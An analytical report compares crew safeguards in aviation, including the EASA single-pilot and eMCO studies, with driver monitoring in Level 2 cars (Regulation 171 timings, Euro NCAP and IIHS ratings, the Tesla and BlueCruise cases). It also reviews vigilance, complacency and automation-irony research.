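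Pilots need separate training to work as a pair. Airlines call this training crew resource management. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, describe a 2014 EASA proposal that set the initial course at 24 hours for multi-pilot operations and at least 8 hours for one pilot in a complex aircraft.

A private driver with a Level 2 car gets a manual and perhaps a quiz on the screen. The driver may have passed a driving test decades before such systems existed, and nobody checks whether they can take over from this one. They have no set procedure for what to look at before and after the car changes lane. Some of this difference from aviation is unavoidable, since no country could put every driver through a simulator twice a year. Because of the difference, the success of supervised autopilots is weak evidence of how well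 untrained people will supervise cars.

Even on airliners, a second pilot is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because two people who have worked the same night shift tend to be tired at the same time. Their lapses are not independent, so multiplying each pilot's chance of missing something does not give the chance that both miss it. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 77% of European airline pilots in a union survey said they had experienced microsleeps, lapses into sleep that last a few seconds, in the cockpit within the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, questioned some 7,200 of them (Daleo, 2026, *Survey*). Tired pilots were probably more likely to answer, and the union has an interest in shorter hours, so the true share may well be lower.

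### Flying with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have asked whether the second pilot needs to be in the cockpit all the time. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept, which could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have only one pilot from take-off to landing. EASA commissioned a study of both from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) that included the German Aerospace Centre. NLR and Deep Blue's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and international pilots' associations among those consulted.

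*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews each flew two scenarios that began with the first officer alone in the cockpit. In one, a passenger fell ill and got steadily worse. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The first officer decided when to call the captain, who came back about two minutes later. To allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, the captain was not supposed to act or join in any decision until 15 minutes after the call.

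In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to be back on duty. In 4 of those 8, the crew changed that decision once the captain was involved. One first officer had picked Lisbon, where a runway restriction would have meant landing with a strong tailwind. Another first officer did wait, and flew on towards Iceland to give the captain time to recover. This took the aircraft away from closer British airports while its display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

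The captains mostly found the 15-minute rule impossible to keep. In 11 of the 18 runs they began to help early, for example by calculating landing performance. Several pilots called the rule artificial, and a captain seems unlikely to sit idle beside a struggling colleague, especially since the captain remains responsible for the flight. But people who have just woken are poor judges of their own alertness, so letting captains decide when they are ready is not a good solution either.

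The researchers stress that nine crews are too few to estimate how often such errors would occur. The captains had been waiting awake in a briefing room or coffee bar, which probably made their return easier than it would be in service. No comparison flights had both pilots present throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of the poor first choices a full crew would have avoided. But a second pilot did catch real errors, and eMCO would suspend that check for hours.

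In a second experiment, in an A320 simulator, Rutten and colleagues report that 80% of crews had high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots flying were bored throughout. Yet crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal operations, and the researchers saw no effect of sleep inertia on performance. This gives the idea some support, but the sample was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Earlier research suggests sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

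The hardest problem is a lone pilot who collapses, or who becomes confused without realising it. In a 1971 simulator study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. Sensors cannot yet do as well as a colleague across the whole range of signs, from closing eyes to illogical inputs. A button that the pilot must press at intervals would detect unconsciousness better than confusion. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that leaves long gaps, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Sudden loss of cabin pressure would be worse still, because at 35,000 feet people have about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

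Toilet breaks are another obstacle, because the solo period was to last up to two and a half hours and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits.

Official US figures for 1980 to 1989, cited in Rutten and colleagues' single-pilot report, record 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations in the same period, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The real difference is probably smaller, because these are accident records and may omit lone pilots who fell ill and recovered. The figures also predate the emergency systems that can now land some small aircraft automatically.

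Subtle incapacitation is far more common than collapse. In a survey for the same project, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or roughly once in 50 ten-hour flights. The survey didn't define the term, so the figure probably includes severe tiredness. Those cases are still relevant, because the concern here is a tired pilot alone in the cockpit.

### Where the debate stands

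The manufacturers argue that modern airliners already fly themselves through most of the cruise, and that new equipment could make up for the missing pilot. They propose systems to detect incapacitation, reduce workload and keep the aircraft stable until the resting pilot returns. Rutten and colleagues assumed that suitable aircraft would also avoid collisions and descend after a loss of pressure automatically. However, the manufacturers didn't give them details of several key systems, including those for detecting incapacitation, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work. They concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" between eMCO and a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated". This conclusion reflects missing evidence as much as danger, and better equipment could change it.

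EASA accepted the conclusion in 2025 and said that cockpit technology must develop before anyone explores the idea further. It is now focusing on a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, with two pilots still on board. This order is sensible because a second pilot can catch the equipment's failures while it is being tested. However, good results with two pilots will not show how the same equipment performs with one.

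Pilots' unions want smaller crews ruled out permanently. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has joined their campaign for at least two pilots on every flight, at every stage, and ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators also extended pilots' permitted hours. Pilots in the Munich experiment worried about such an extension. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because each pilot had slept on the way, a lone pilot might hesitate to wake a colleague over something that could turn out to be minor.

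Trade reports in 2025 described the idea as stalled. afm.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) linked EASA's pause to union opposition and predicted that Airbus would continue its research. FLYER, a British aviation magazine, reported that the ECA also thought the idea had stalled only "for the time being".

In September 2026 the FAA ended an exemption that had for 40 years let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. Business jet pilots usually work under looser supervision than airline pilots, but the breaches, like the captains'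 failure to wait the full 15 minutes, are a warning for any scheme that relies on special procedures to make solo flying safe.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is preparing specific requirements for artificial intelligence in aviation, including cockpit systems. As of December 2026, both pilots of a European airliner stay on duty in the cockpit during cruise, except for short breaks and, on some flights, a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the seat. EASA's guidance recommends that a pilot wait another 20 minutes after this rest before taking control.

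## How cars check that the driver is watching

Level 2 cars have no second pilot to notice lapses, so they rely on driver monitoring. Sensors and software estimate whether the driver is engaged from the driver's hands, gaze or head position. The sensors measure things that usually go with attention, not attention itself.

### What the sensors measure

The simplest method uses a torque sensor, which measures twisting force on the steering wheel. According to *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK Department for Transport, the software treats the slight resistance of a hand as a sign that the driver is holding the wheel. It must measure this resistance over a period of time to detect a hand reliably, which delays the first warning. The sensor also can't detect where the driver is looking, so someone reading a message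 can answer the warning with a small movement of the wheel and carry on reading.

A capacitive wheel has touch sensors around the rim, so it responds to contact instead of force. One supplier says its version can tell a full grip from a palm or a fingertip and report a change in less than half a second. Carsten and colleagues recommend this method over torque sensing, but it still checks only the driver's hands.

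A cabin camera, usually mounted behind the steering wheel, estimates where the driver is looking, and uses head position if it can't see the eyes. It can distinguish a glance at the mirror from one at the central screen. Sunglasses, bright sunlight or the steering wheel can block its view. More cameras would help, but they would cost more and need more computing power.

Even a perfect view of a driver's eyes would not show whether the driver's mind is wandering. People who are daydreaming or absorbed in a hands-free call tend to stare straight ahead and check the edges of the scene less often. Researchers can measure this narrowing of gaze, but when the European Commission was drafting its rules on distraction warnings, manufacturers said the technology in cars could not detect it.

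Drivers who are determined to defeat any of these methods can often do so.

### Eighteen seconds at 120 km/h

Suppose a driver travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, looks down at a phone and doesn't look up again. In the original UN Regulation 171, UNECE sets the latest time for each step of the car's response:

| Time since looking away | Distance travelled | What the car must do by then |
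|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 167 m | Ask the driver to look at the road, normally with a visual signal plus sound or vibration |
| 8 seconds | 267 m | Repeat the request more intensely, always with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | 433 m | Give a "direct control alert", telling the driver to take over at once |
| 18 seconds | 600 m | Start the driver unavailability response, which brings the car to a safe stop |

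The car is still moving at full speed when the last step begins. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, a gentle rate chosen here for illustration, it takes another 17 seconds and 278 metres to stop. By the time it stops, it has travelled almost 900 metres without anyone watching the road.

Manufacturers may warn drivers sooner or skip steps in the warning sequence, but a car that waits the full five seconds gives its first warning too late for many hazards. If a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead when the driver looks away, a car travelling at 120 km/h reaches it after 4.5 seconds, half a second before the regulation requires any warning. The warnings can end a long lapse, and the prospect of one may discourage some drivers from looking away, but they offer little protection during the first few seconds.

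The limits for hands are looser. The car must ask for hands on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. It must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds. This is much stricter than the older UN Regulation 79, which lets a car wait 15 seconds before showing a visual warning and 30 before sounding one. After a minute, the older rule requires the steering assistance to switch off, even though the driver may not be paying attention. Carsten and colleagues mention even longer delays in the United States, of up to 70 seconds, in Tesla and Hyundai systems that adjust the delay to the road and traffic.

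### When a glance counts as attention

The timer that measures how long the driver has looked away resets once they look back at a relevant area for long enough. Regulation 171 lets the manufacturer decide how long that is, depending on the situation, but sets a minimum of 200 milliseconds. At 120 km/h, the car travels less than seven metres in that time. A driver may be able to fix their eyes on one point in 200 milliseconds, but can hardly work out what the traffic is doing.

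If this minimum were the only rule, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat the cycle indefinitely, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time without triggering a warning. To prevent this, UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away, such as resetting the timer only after a longer look at the road. However, it doesn't specify how many glances are too many, so the protection depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the approval authority accepts.

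The regulation is also lenient with drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. A manufacturer has to lock drivers out of the system for prolonged inattention only after the car has started the unavailability response more than once, and the lock-out ends when the driver next restarts the car.

The dashboard and instrument panel don't count as areas relevant to driving. ETSC proposed this because many cars show driving information on the same screen as music and apps, and manufacturers might otherwise have treated a long look at the screen as part of driving.

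The later amendments mainly change the check on hands, because they allow hands-off driving on motorways. Mütze, ETSC's automation expert, explains in the briefing *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (2024) that under the proposal, drivers get no warning for letting go of the wheel as long as they keep their eyes on the road. This makes the camera the main safeguard. Mütze objects that regulators are relying on a camera with known gaps to monitor drivers, who are themselves bad at supervising a machine. Some drivers also trust the system so much that they see a hazard developing and still don't intervene, which a gaze camera cannot detect.

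### Two seconds, three and a half, or five

ETSC argued for a shorter limit before countries voted on the original regulation. Mütze's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024) proposed that the first warning come after 3.5 seconds, or preferably two. The main evidence is a 2006 study in which researchers recorded people's everyday driving. Glances away from the road lasting more than two seconds, for any purpose, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving.

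The study doesn't settle where the limit should be for Level 2 cars. Its drivers were steering for themselves, whereas a Level 2 car keeps its lane and distance, which removes some of the danger of looking away. Looking away is still dangerous when the system fails to detect a hazard, which is why the car needs a supervisor. The five-second limit has even less support. According to Mütze, it came from simplifying a different EU rule, which requires a distraction warning after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h and allows 1.5 seconds more in exceptional situations. Regulation 171 in effect made the exceptional five seconds the normal limit.

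That EU rule also applies to ordinary driving, but it covers only long looks towards the lap or feet. Drivers are more inclined to do something else when the car is steering, so it is hard to see why they should get more time to look away then.

The main objection to early warnings is that they annoy drivers. Carsten and colleagues report that truck drivers found a two-second threshold annoying, and suggest three seconds instead. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a conversation with someone at a monitoring supplier who cited no study. The concern is still reasonable, because drivers who get constant warnings may learn to ignore them, as aircraft crews do with nuisance alerts. A limit of about three seconds seems a better compromise than either two or five, and it could be shorter near a school than on an empty motorway.

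### What the safety ratings reward

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, encourages carmakers to vary how long a driver can be distracted before the car gives a warning. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) lets manufacturers wait up to one and a half times as long before warning about a long distraction when the car is assisting, for example 4.5 seconds instead of three. In return, the warnings must adapt to conditions such as nearby pedestrians, speeding or a possible collision within three seconds. In at least one kind of demanding situation, they must be as strict as in manual driving.

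Driver monitoring is worth 25 points. Five are for detecting hands on the wheel, and systems that rely on steering torque alone get none of them. The other 20 are for detecting long distractions, repeated short glances and phone use, and for responding with warnings or changes to the assistance. Testers consider both drivers who turn their head and drivers who move only their eyes, because eye movement alone is harder to detect. The 20 points include a bonus for systems that lock the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions in half an hour. This lockout is much stricter than Regulation 171's minimum.

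The scoring also discourages manufacturers from offering more assistance than their monitoring can support. Euro NCAP scores vehicle assistance and driver engagement out of 100 each and counts only the lower score. It then adds up to 100 points for safety backup, which covers emergencies and failures. A car with 90 points for assistance, 60 for engagement and 80 for backup gets 140, which earns a "Good" grade. Another 20 points for engagement would raise the grade to "Very good", while better steering would add nothing. In Euro NCAP's first assisted-driving gradings, in 2020, the Tesla Model 3 did very well on assistance but got only "Moderate" because it did so poorly on engagement.

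However, a car could be graded "Very good" under the current scheme without earning any points for driver monitoring. Engagement also includes points for an honest system name, clear displays and easy steering override, so under the protocol's scoring rules such a car could still get 75 for engagement and 90 for backup, which is enough for that grade. Euro NCAP does withhold the driver monitoring points in the car's main star rating, but a buyer who looks only at the assisted driving grade could get the wrong impression.

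The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, rates the safeguards separately from how well the car drives. It expects a system to monitor both where the driver's face is pointing and what their hands are doing. An inattentive driver should get alerts through two senses within 15 seconds, and a third type of alert or an emergency slowdown within 20. These time limits are looser than Regulation 171's, but in the first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS still rated 11 of 14 systems "poor", two "marginal", one, from Lexus, "acceptable", and none "good". Some failed for reasons other than monitoring, such as working when the driver's seat belt was unfastened, so a "poor" rating doesn't necessarily mean that a system ignored inattentive drivers. IIHS has not shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

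### The Autopilot recall

The best-documented case of weak monitoring is Tesla's Autopilot, which for years relied mainly on steering torque to check that the driver was paying attention. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to release a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

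NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes when it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier in the industry because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with an Autopilot that they could use almost anywhere. The crash figures show that many drivers were not supervising when they needed to, even though their cars had a system meant to keep them attentive. The figures don't measure how often Autopilot crashed per kilometre, or how many of these drivers would have crashed without it.

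The day after closing the case, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had still crashed, and NHTSA's own early tests raised concerns. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Making a safety measure optional is strange, since the drivers who most need it are probably the least likely to choose it.

More alerts can change what drivers do. In an IIHS field study, 14 people who were new to Autopilot used a Tesla for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles (about 19,000 km) with the system on. They received 3,858 attention warnings and usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. About half of the warnings came when a driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, so the torque sensor produced many false alarms. Over time, drivers let fewer warnings escalate, but they also did more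 unrelated things around the time of the warnings. They had learned how to satisfy the system, which they could do without watching the road. With only 14 drivers and one type of car, the study can't show how common this is, but it shows that a quick response to a warning is poor evidence of attention.

Lock-outs don't seem to be rare. In an IIHS survey that Carsten and colleagues cite, 44% of users of General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise and 38% of Autopilot users said the system had locked them out for ignoring warnings. Only 10% of Super Cruise users and 16% of Autopilot users said they had never had an inattention warning, compared with 38% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Carsten and colleagues suggest that Nissan's system kept drivers more engaged because they had to share the steering with it. But fewer warnings could also mean that a system detects less of the inattention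 that occurs, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Whether a camera solves the torque sensor's main problem depends largely on how the software interprets the driver's gaze, as two crashes in early 2024 showed. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E driving hands-free on BlueCruise at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order manufacturers to change anything, examined the two together in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

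In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at almost exactly 120 km/h and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. The camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Looking at | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s, then impact |

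The software classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Ford's system gave its first warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. Neither the driver nor the car braked. Moments earlier, a woman driving ahead of him without automation had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time.

ETSC's two-second limit would not have triggered a warning in those five seconds, because no single glance at the screen lasted that long. A system would have had to add the glances up. NTSB estimates that the driver spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. A two-second limit would have helped earlier, though, since two longer lapses had already triggered warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He seems to have looked up after the second warning, because no more followed, but within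 three seconds he was looking at the screen again instead of supervising the car.

The crash in Philadelphia happened eight days later. The driver was going about 72 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she hit two stopped cars, killing two people. She was impaired by alcohol and possibly further by cannabis, and was probably using her phone. Yet the camera data showed her looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. Investigators recreated her position in a similar car and found that the software could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone in line with it.

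Ford had not designed the camera to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. The car had a separate feature that detected drowsiness from changes in how the driver steered, but it was not useful when the steering was automated.

The original Regulation 171 uses the same basic timings as Ford did, with a first warning after five seconds of looking away and a reset after at least 0.2 seconds of looking at the road. It also requires European manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, which might have caught the San Antonio driver. NTSB recommended that Ford adopt such a strategy in its new cars, distinguish real glances at the road from glances at objects in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. NTSB had already asked NHTSA in 2020 to help develop a performance standard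 and then make it compulsory, but the United States still has neither the standard nor the requirement.

### Drivers asleep at the wheel

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked the US transportation secretary to act on Tesla drivers who sleep while using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Sleeping drivers ought to be easier to detect than distracted ones, because their eyes stay closed. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Krishnamoorthi's letter cited an NBC News investigation, which found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes the drivers more cautiously as asleep or otherwise distracted, and adds that police in California had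 issued 13 citations.

Videos of sleeping drivers can't show how common the behavior is. People film and share what is unusual, some clips may be staged, and nobody knows how many sleeping drivers go unfilmed. A short clip also doesn't prove that the monitoring failed, because a car following the timeline in Regulation 171 could carry a sleeping driver for 18 seconds before it began to stop. Drivers' own accounts are more worrying. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system is running, and said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." If even a small share of owners do the same, the monitoring is failing for long periods.

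This also matters for Europe, where RDW's approval of Tesla's system relied heavily on strict monitoring. The US videos are not direct evidence about the European version, which drivers can use only after passing a tutorial and a quiz. According to Popa, RDW has kept its assessment confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024, so outsiders can't easily check how well the monitoring handles a driver who falls asleep. Euro NCAP's protocol rewards cars for responding to sleep, for example with a warning and a longer following distance, but sleep and microsleeps together account for only 10 of the 200 available points.

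Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". The message suggests FSD, which needs an alert supervisor, to a driver the car has just identified as drowsy. A drowsy person who is going to keep driving anyway may well be safer for the next few minutes if the car is steering, but a message telling the driver to stop and rest would be more consistent with Tesla's manual, which says that the driver remains responsible.

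## Why attention and skill decline when automation works well

Driver monitoring is necessary because people tend to stop watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. Psychologists distinguish four effects that can leave a supervisor unready. The vigilance decrement means that people become worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch. Complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable. Loss of situation awareness means losing track of what is happening, and loss of manual skill means no longer being able to do the job well by hand. The distinction matters because a remedy for one effect can fail to help with another or even make it worse.

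### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reason to concentrate, but according to *Workload Transition*, they missed more signals the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth imitated the radar screen with a clock test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and the observer had to report the occasional double step. Double steps occurred 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour session. Observers missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more in each later half-hour. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that most later studies that tracked performance over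 time found a similar curve, with a steep early drop followed by a slower decline or a plateau.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, note that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that simple instructions to stay alert, in car manuals and dashboard messages, may do little.

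Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, which is a loss of sensitivity, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits:

*sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer starts a watch by detecting 85% of signals with a false alarm rate of 1%, which gives a d′ of about 3.4, and later detects only 73% of signals. If the false alarm rate has also fallen, to 0.3%, d′ is still 3.4 and the observer has only become more cautious about reporting signals. If it is still 1%, d′ has dropped to 2.9 and the observer has become worse at telling signals from non-signals. False alarms are so rare in many of these experiments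 that it is hard to tell which has happened.

Klein and Feltmate also discuss a simpler possibility, that people look away from the display or daydream for a while. This is probably the most important explanation for drivers, who have a phone, a screen and passengers to distract them, whereas Mackworth's observers had only a dial to look at. His clock test also produced a signal every two and a half minutes on average, while a good Level 2 system may need no correction for hours.

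### Checking less because the system works

Mackworth's observers had a single task, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people with several. In two experiments, 40 participants used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

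After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with roughly four-fifths for those using automation whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

Complacency in this sense looks like a way of dividing attention. People with other things to do stop checking whatever seems steady. An extra task, the obvious remedy for a supervisor's boredom, therefore competes with the checking. A Level 2 driver officially has only one task but can easily add another by picking up a phone.

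The experiment is evidence that predictable automation makes people worse monitors. It is sometimes taken as proof that better automation does so, but the constant group included people whose automation was predictably poor. Other research cited by US crash investigators does link rare failures to poorer detection.

### Losing the picture and losing the skill

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to understand the situation. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a simulated navigation task in which a computer helped choose the route until its help failed. Before the failure, depending on the condition, participants decided alone, received advice, approved the computer's choice, could veto it, or left the decision entirely to the computer.

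People who had left everything to the computer took longer to make their next decision than those who had worked by hand. They had taken in much the same facts but understood less of what the facts meant. The loss was smaller for people who had kept more of the decision themselves, which suggests that active involvement helps in a way that watching alone does not.

Pilots seem to retain their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and abnormal scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without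 a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

The sample of sixteen pilots was small, and all of them had years of flying experience and regular simulator checks. The results may not hold for people who learn to fly with automation from the start. For drivers, loss of skill is probably a smaller problem than loss of attention, at least while they use assistance mainly on motorways and still drive by hand in town. That could change for new drivers whose cars assist them everywhere.

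### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge connected most of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a decade before the complacency experiments. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. It describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The most important of these are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

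Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, particularly the judgement of when and how strongly to act. A once-expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual even though theirs has declined.

Operators also need to know how the process works and what state it is in. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to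 get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act with much less knowledge of its state.

Vigilance research suggests that watching the automation is no easier than running the process. Alarms can help, but someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If the computer uses more information than the operator can follow, the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

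Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the most investment in operator training. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she recommends not building the process. When failures develop more slowly, operators can use well-rehearsed manual actions to gain time. Automation should also fail obviously and not hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Making it fail more often just to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it.

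Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and some of its claims are too strong. Bainbridge writes that nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but Mackworth's observers still caught more than 70% of the signals after two hours. The point about checking a superior computer applies less to driving than to a chemical plant, because a driver can see that the car is heading for a lorry without following the software's calculations. The rest has held up well, although the results from the 747 pilots suggest that hand-eye skills last longer than Bainbridge expected.

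### When a better system is worse

In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC warns, as UNECE does, that drivers supervise a system less well when it is more capable. An improvement to the system makes the car more dangerous if supervision declines enough to outweigh it, but ETSC gives no figures for the decline.

Suppose a Level 2 car needs its driver to intervene once every 100 km, and an upgrade reduces this to once every 10,000 km. Then

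*missed interventions = (distance driven ÷ distance between needed interventions) × miss rate*

With some invented miss rates, a million kilometres of driving gives:

| System and driver | Interventions needed | Miss rate | Interventions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 |
| After, driver fairly attentive | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After, driver often inattentive | 100 | 20% | 20 |
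| After, driver mostly inattentive | 100 | 50% | 50 |

After the upgrade, the driver needs to intervene a hundred times less often, so the total number of missed interventions rises only if the miss rate increases more than a hundredfold. Because the miss rate can't exceed 100%, this is possible only if the driver was very dependable beforehand, missing less than 1% of needed interventions.

In the complacency experiment, the miss rate was three to four times as high with constant automation as with variable automation, far short of a hundredfold increase. Participants with variable automation already missed about a fifth of the failures, so the rate could rise at most about fivefold. A driver who has to correct the car every 100 km probably misses a much smaller share, so that rate could rise by a much larger factor.

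The total number of misses also doesn't show how serious each one is. Upgrades may fix common, mild problems first, such as drifting where lane markings are worn, and leave rare, dangerous ones, such as failing to detect a stationary vehicle at night. Drivers may also use a better system more. But if the system improves enough, the driver's attention hardly matters. A car that needed help once in ten million kilometres would average one missed intervention over that distance even if the driver slept the whole way. The most dangerous stage is likely to be in between, when the system works well enough that drivers stop paying attention but still needs them to intervene.

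### What drivers do after weeks of use

Studies on real roads mostly find that drivers pay less attention when they use assistance systems. Carsten and colleagues concluded from their review that drivers are less attentive with hands-on Level 2 systems than when driving manually, and less attentive still with hands-off systems. They were less sure that the findings apply in Britain, because hands-off systems were then available only in North America, where drivers are generally much more likely to do other things at the wheel.

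Drivers' attention can decline within a month. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers. By the end of the trial, those whose car could centre itself in the lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or letting go of the wheel.

The main contrary evidence comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) recorded about 20 Teslas over some 323,000 miles (520,000 km), roughly a third of that distance on Autopilot, for *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They examined how drivers took back control in tricky situations and concluded that the drivers had kept "functional vigilance", meaning that they still noticed and dealt with the problems that mattered. This does not directly contradict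 the studies of glances and hands, because a person can look away more often and still intervene when necessary.

The sample probably explains part of the result. The drivers were early owners who had chosen the technology and agreed to have cameras in their cars. Their version of Autopilot also ran into trouble about every ten miles, like the car before the upgrade in the example above, so they had constant practice and little reason to trust it too much. The finding is good evidence that people can supervise an imperfect system, but weak evidence about a system that goes for months without a serious mistake. A few hundred thousand miles is also too little to show how often drivers miss rare, deadly hazards.

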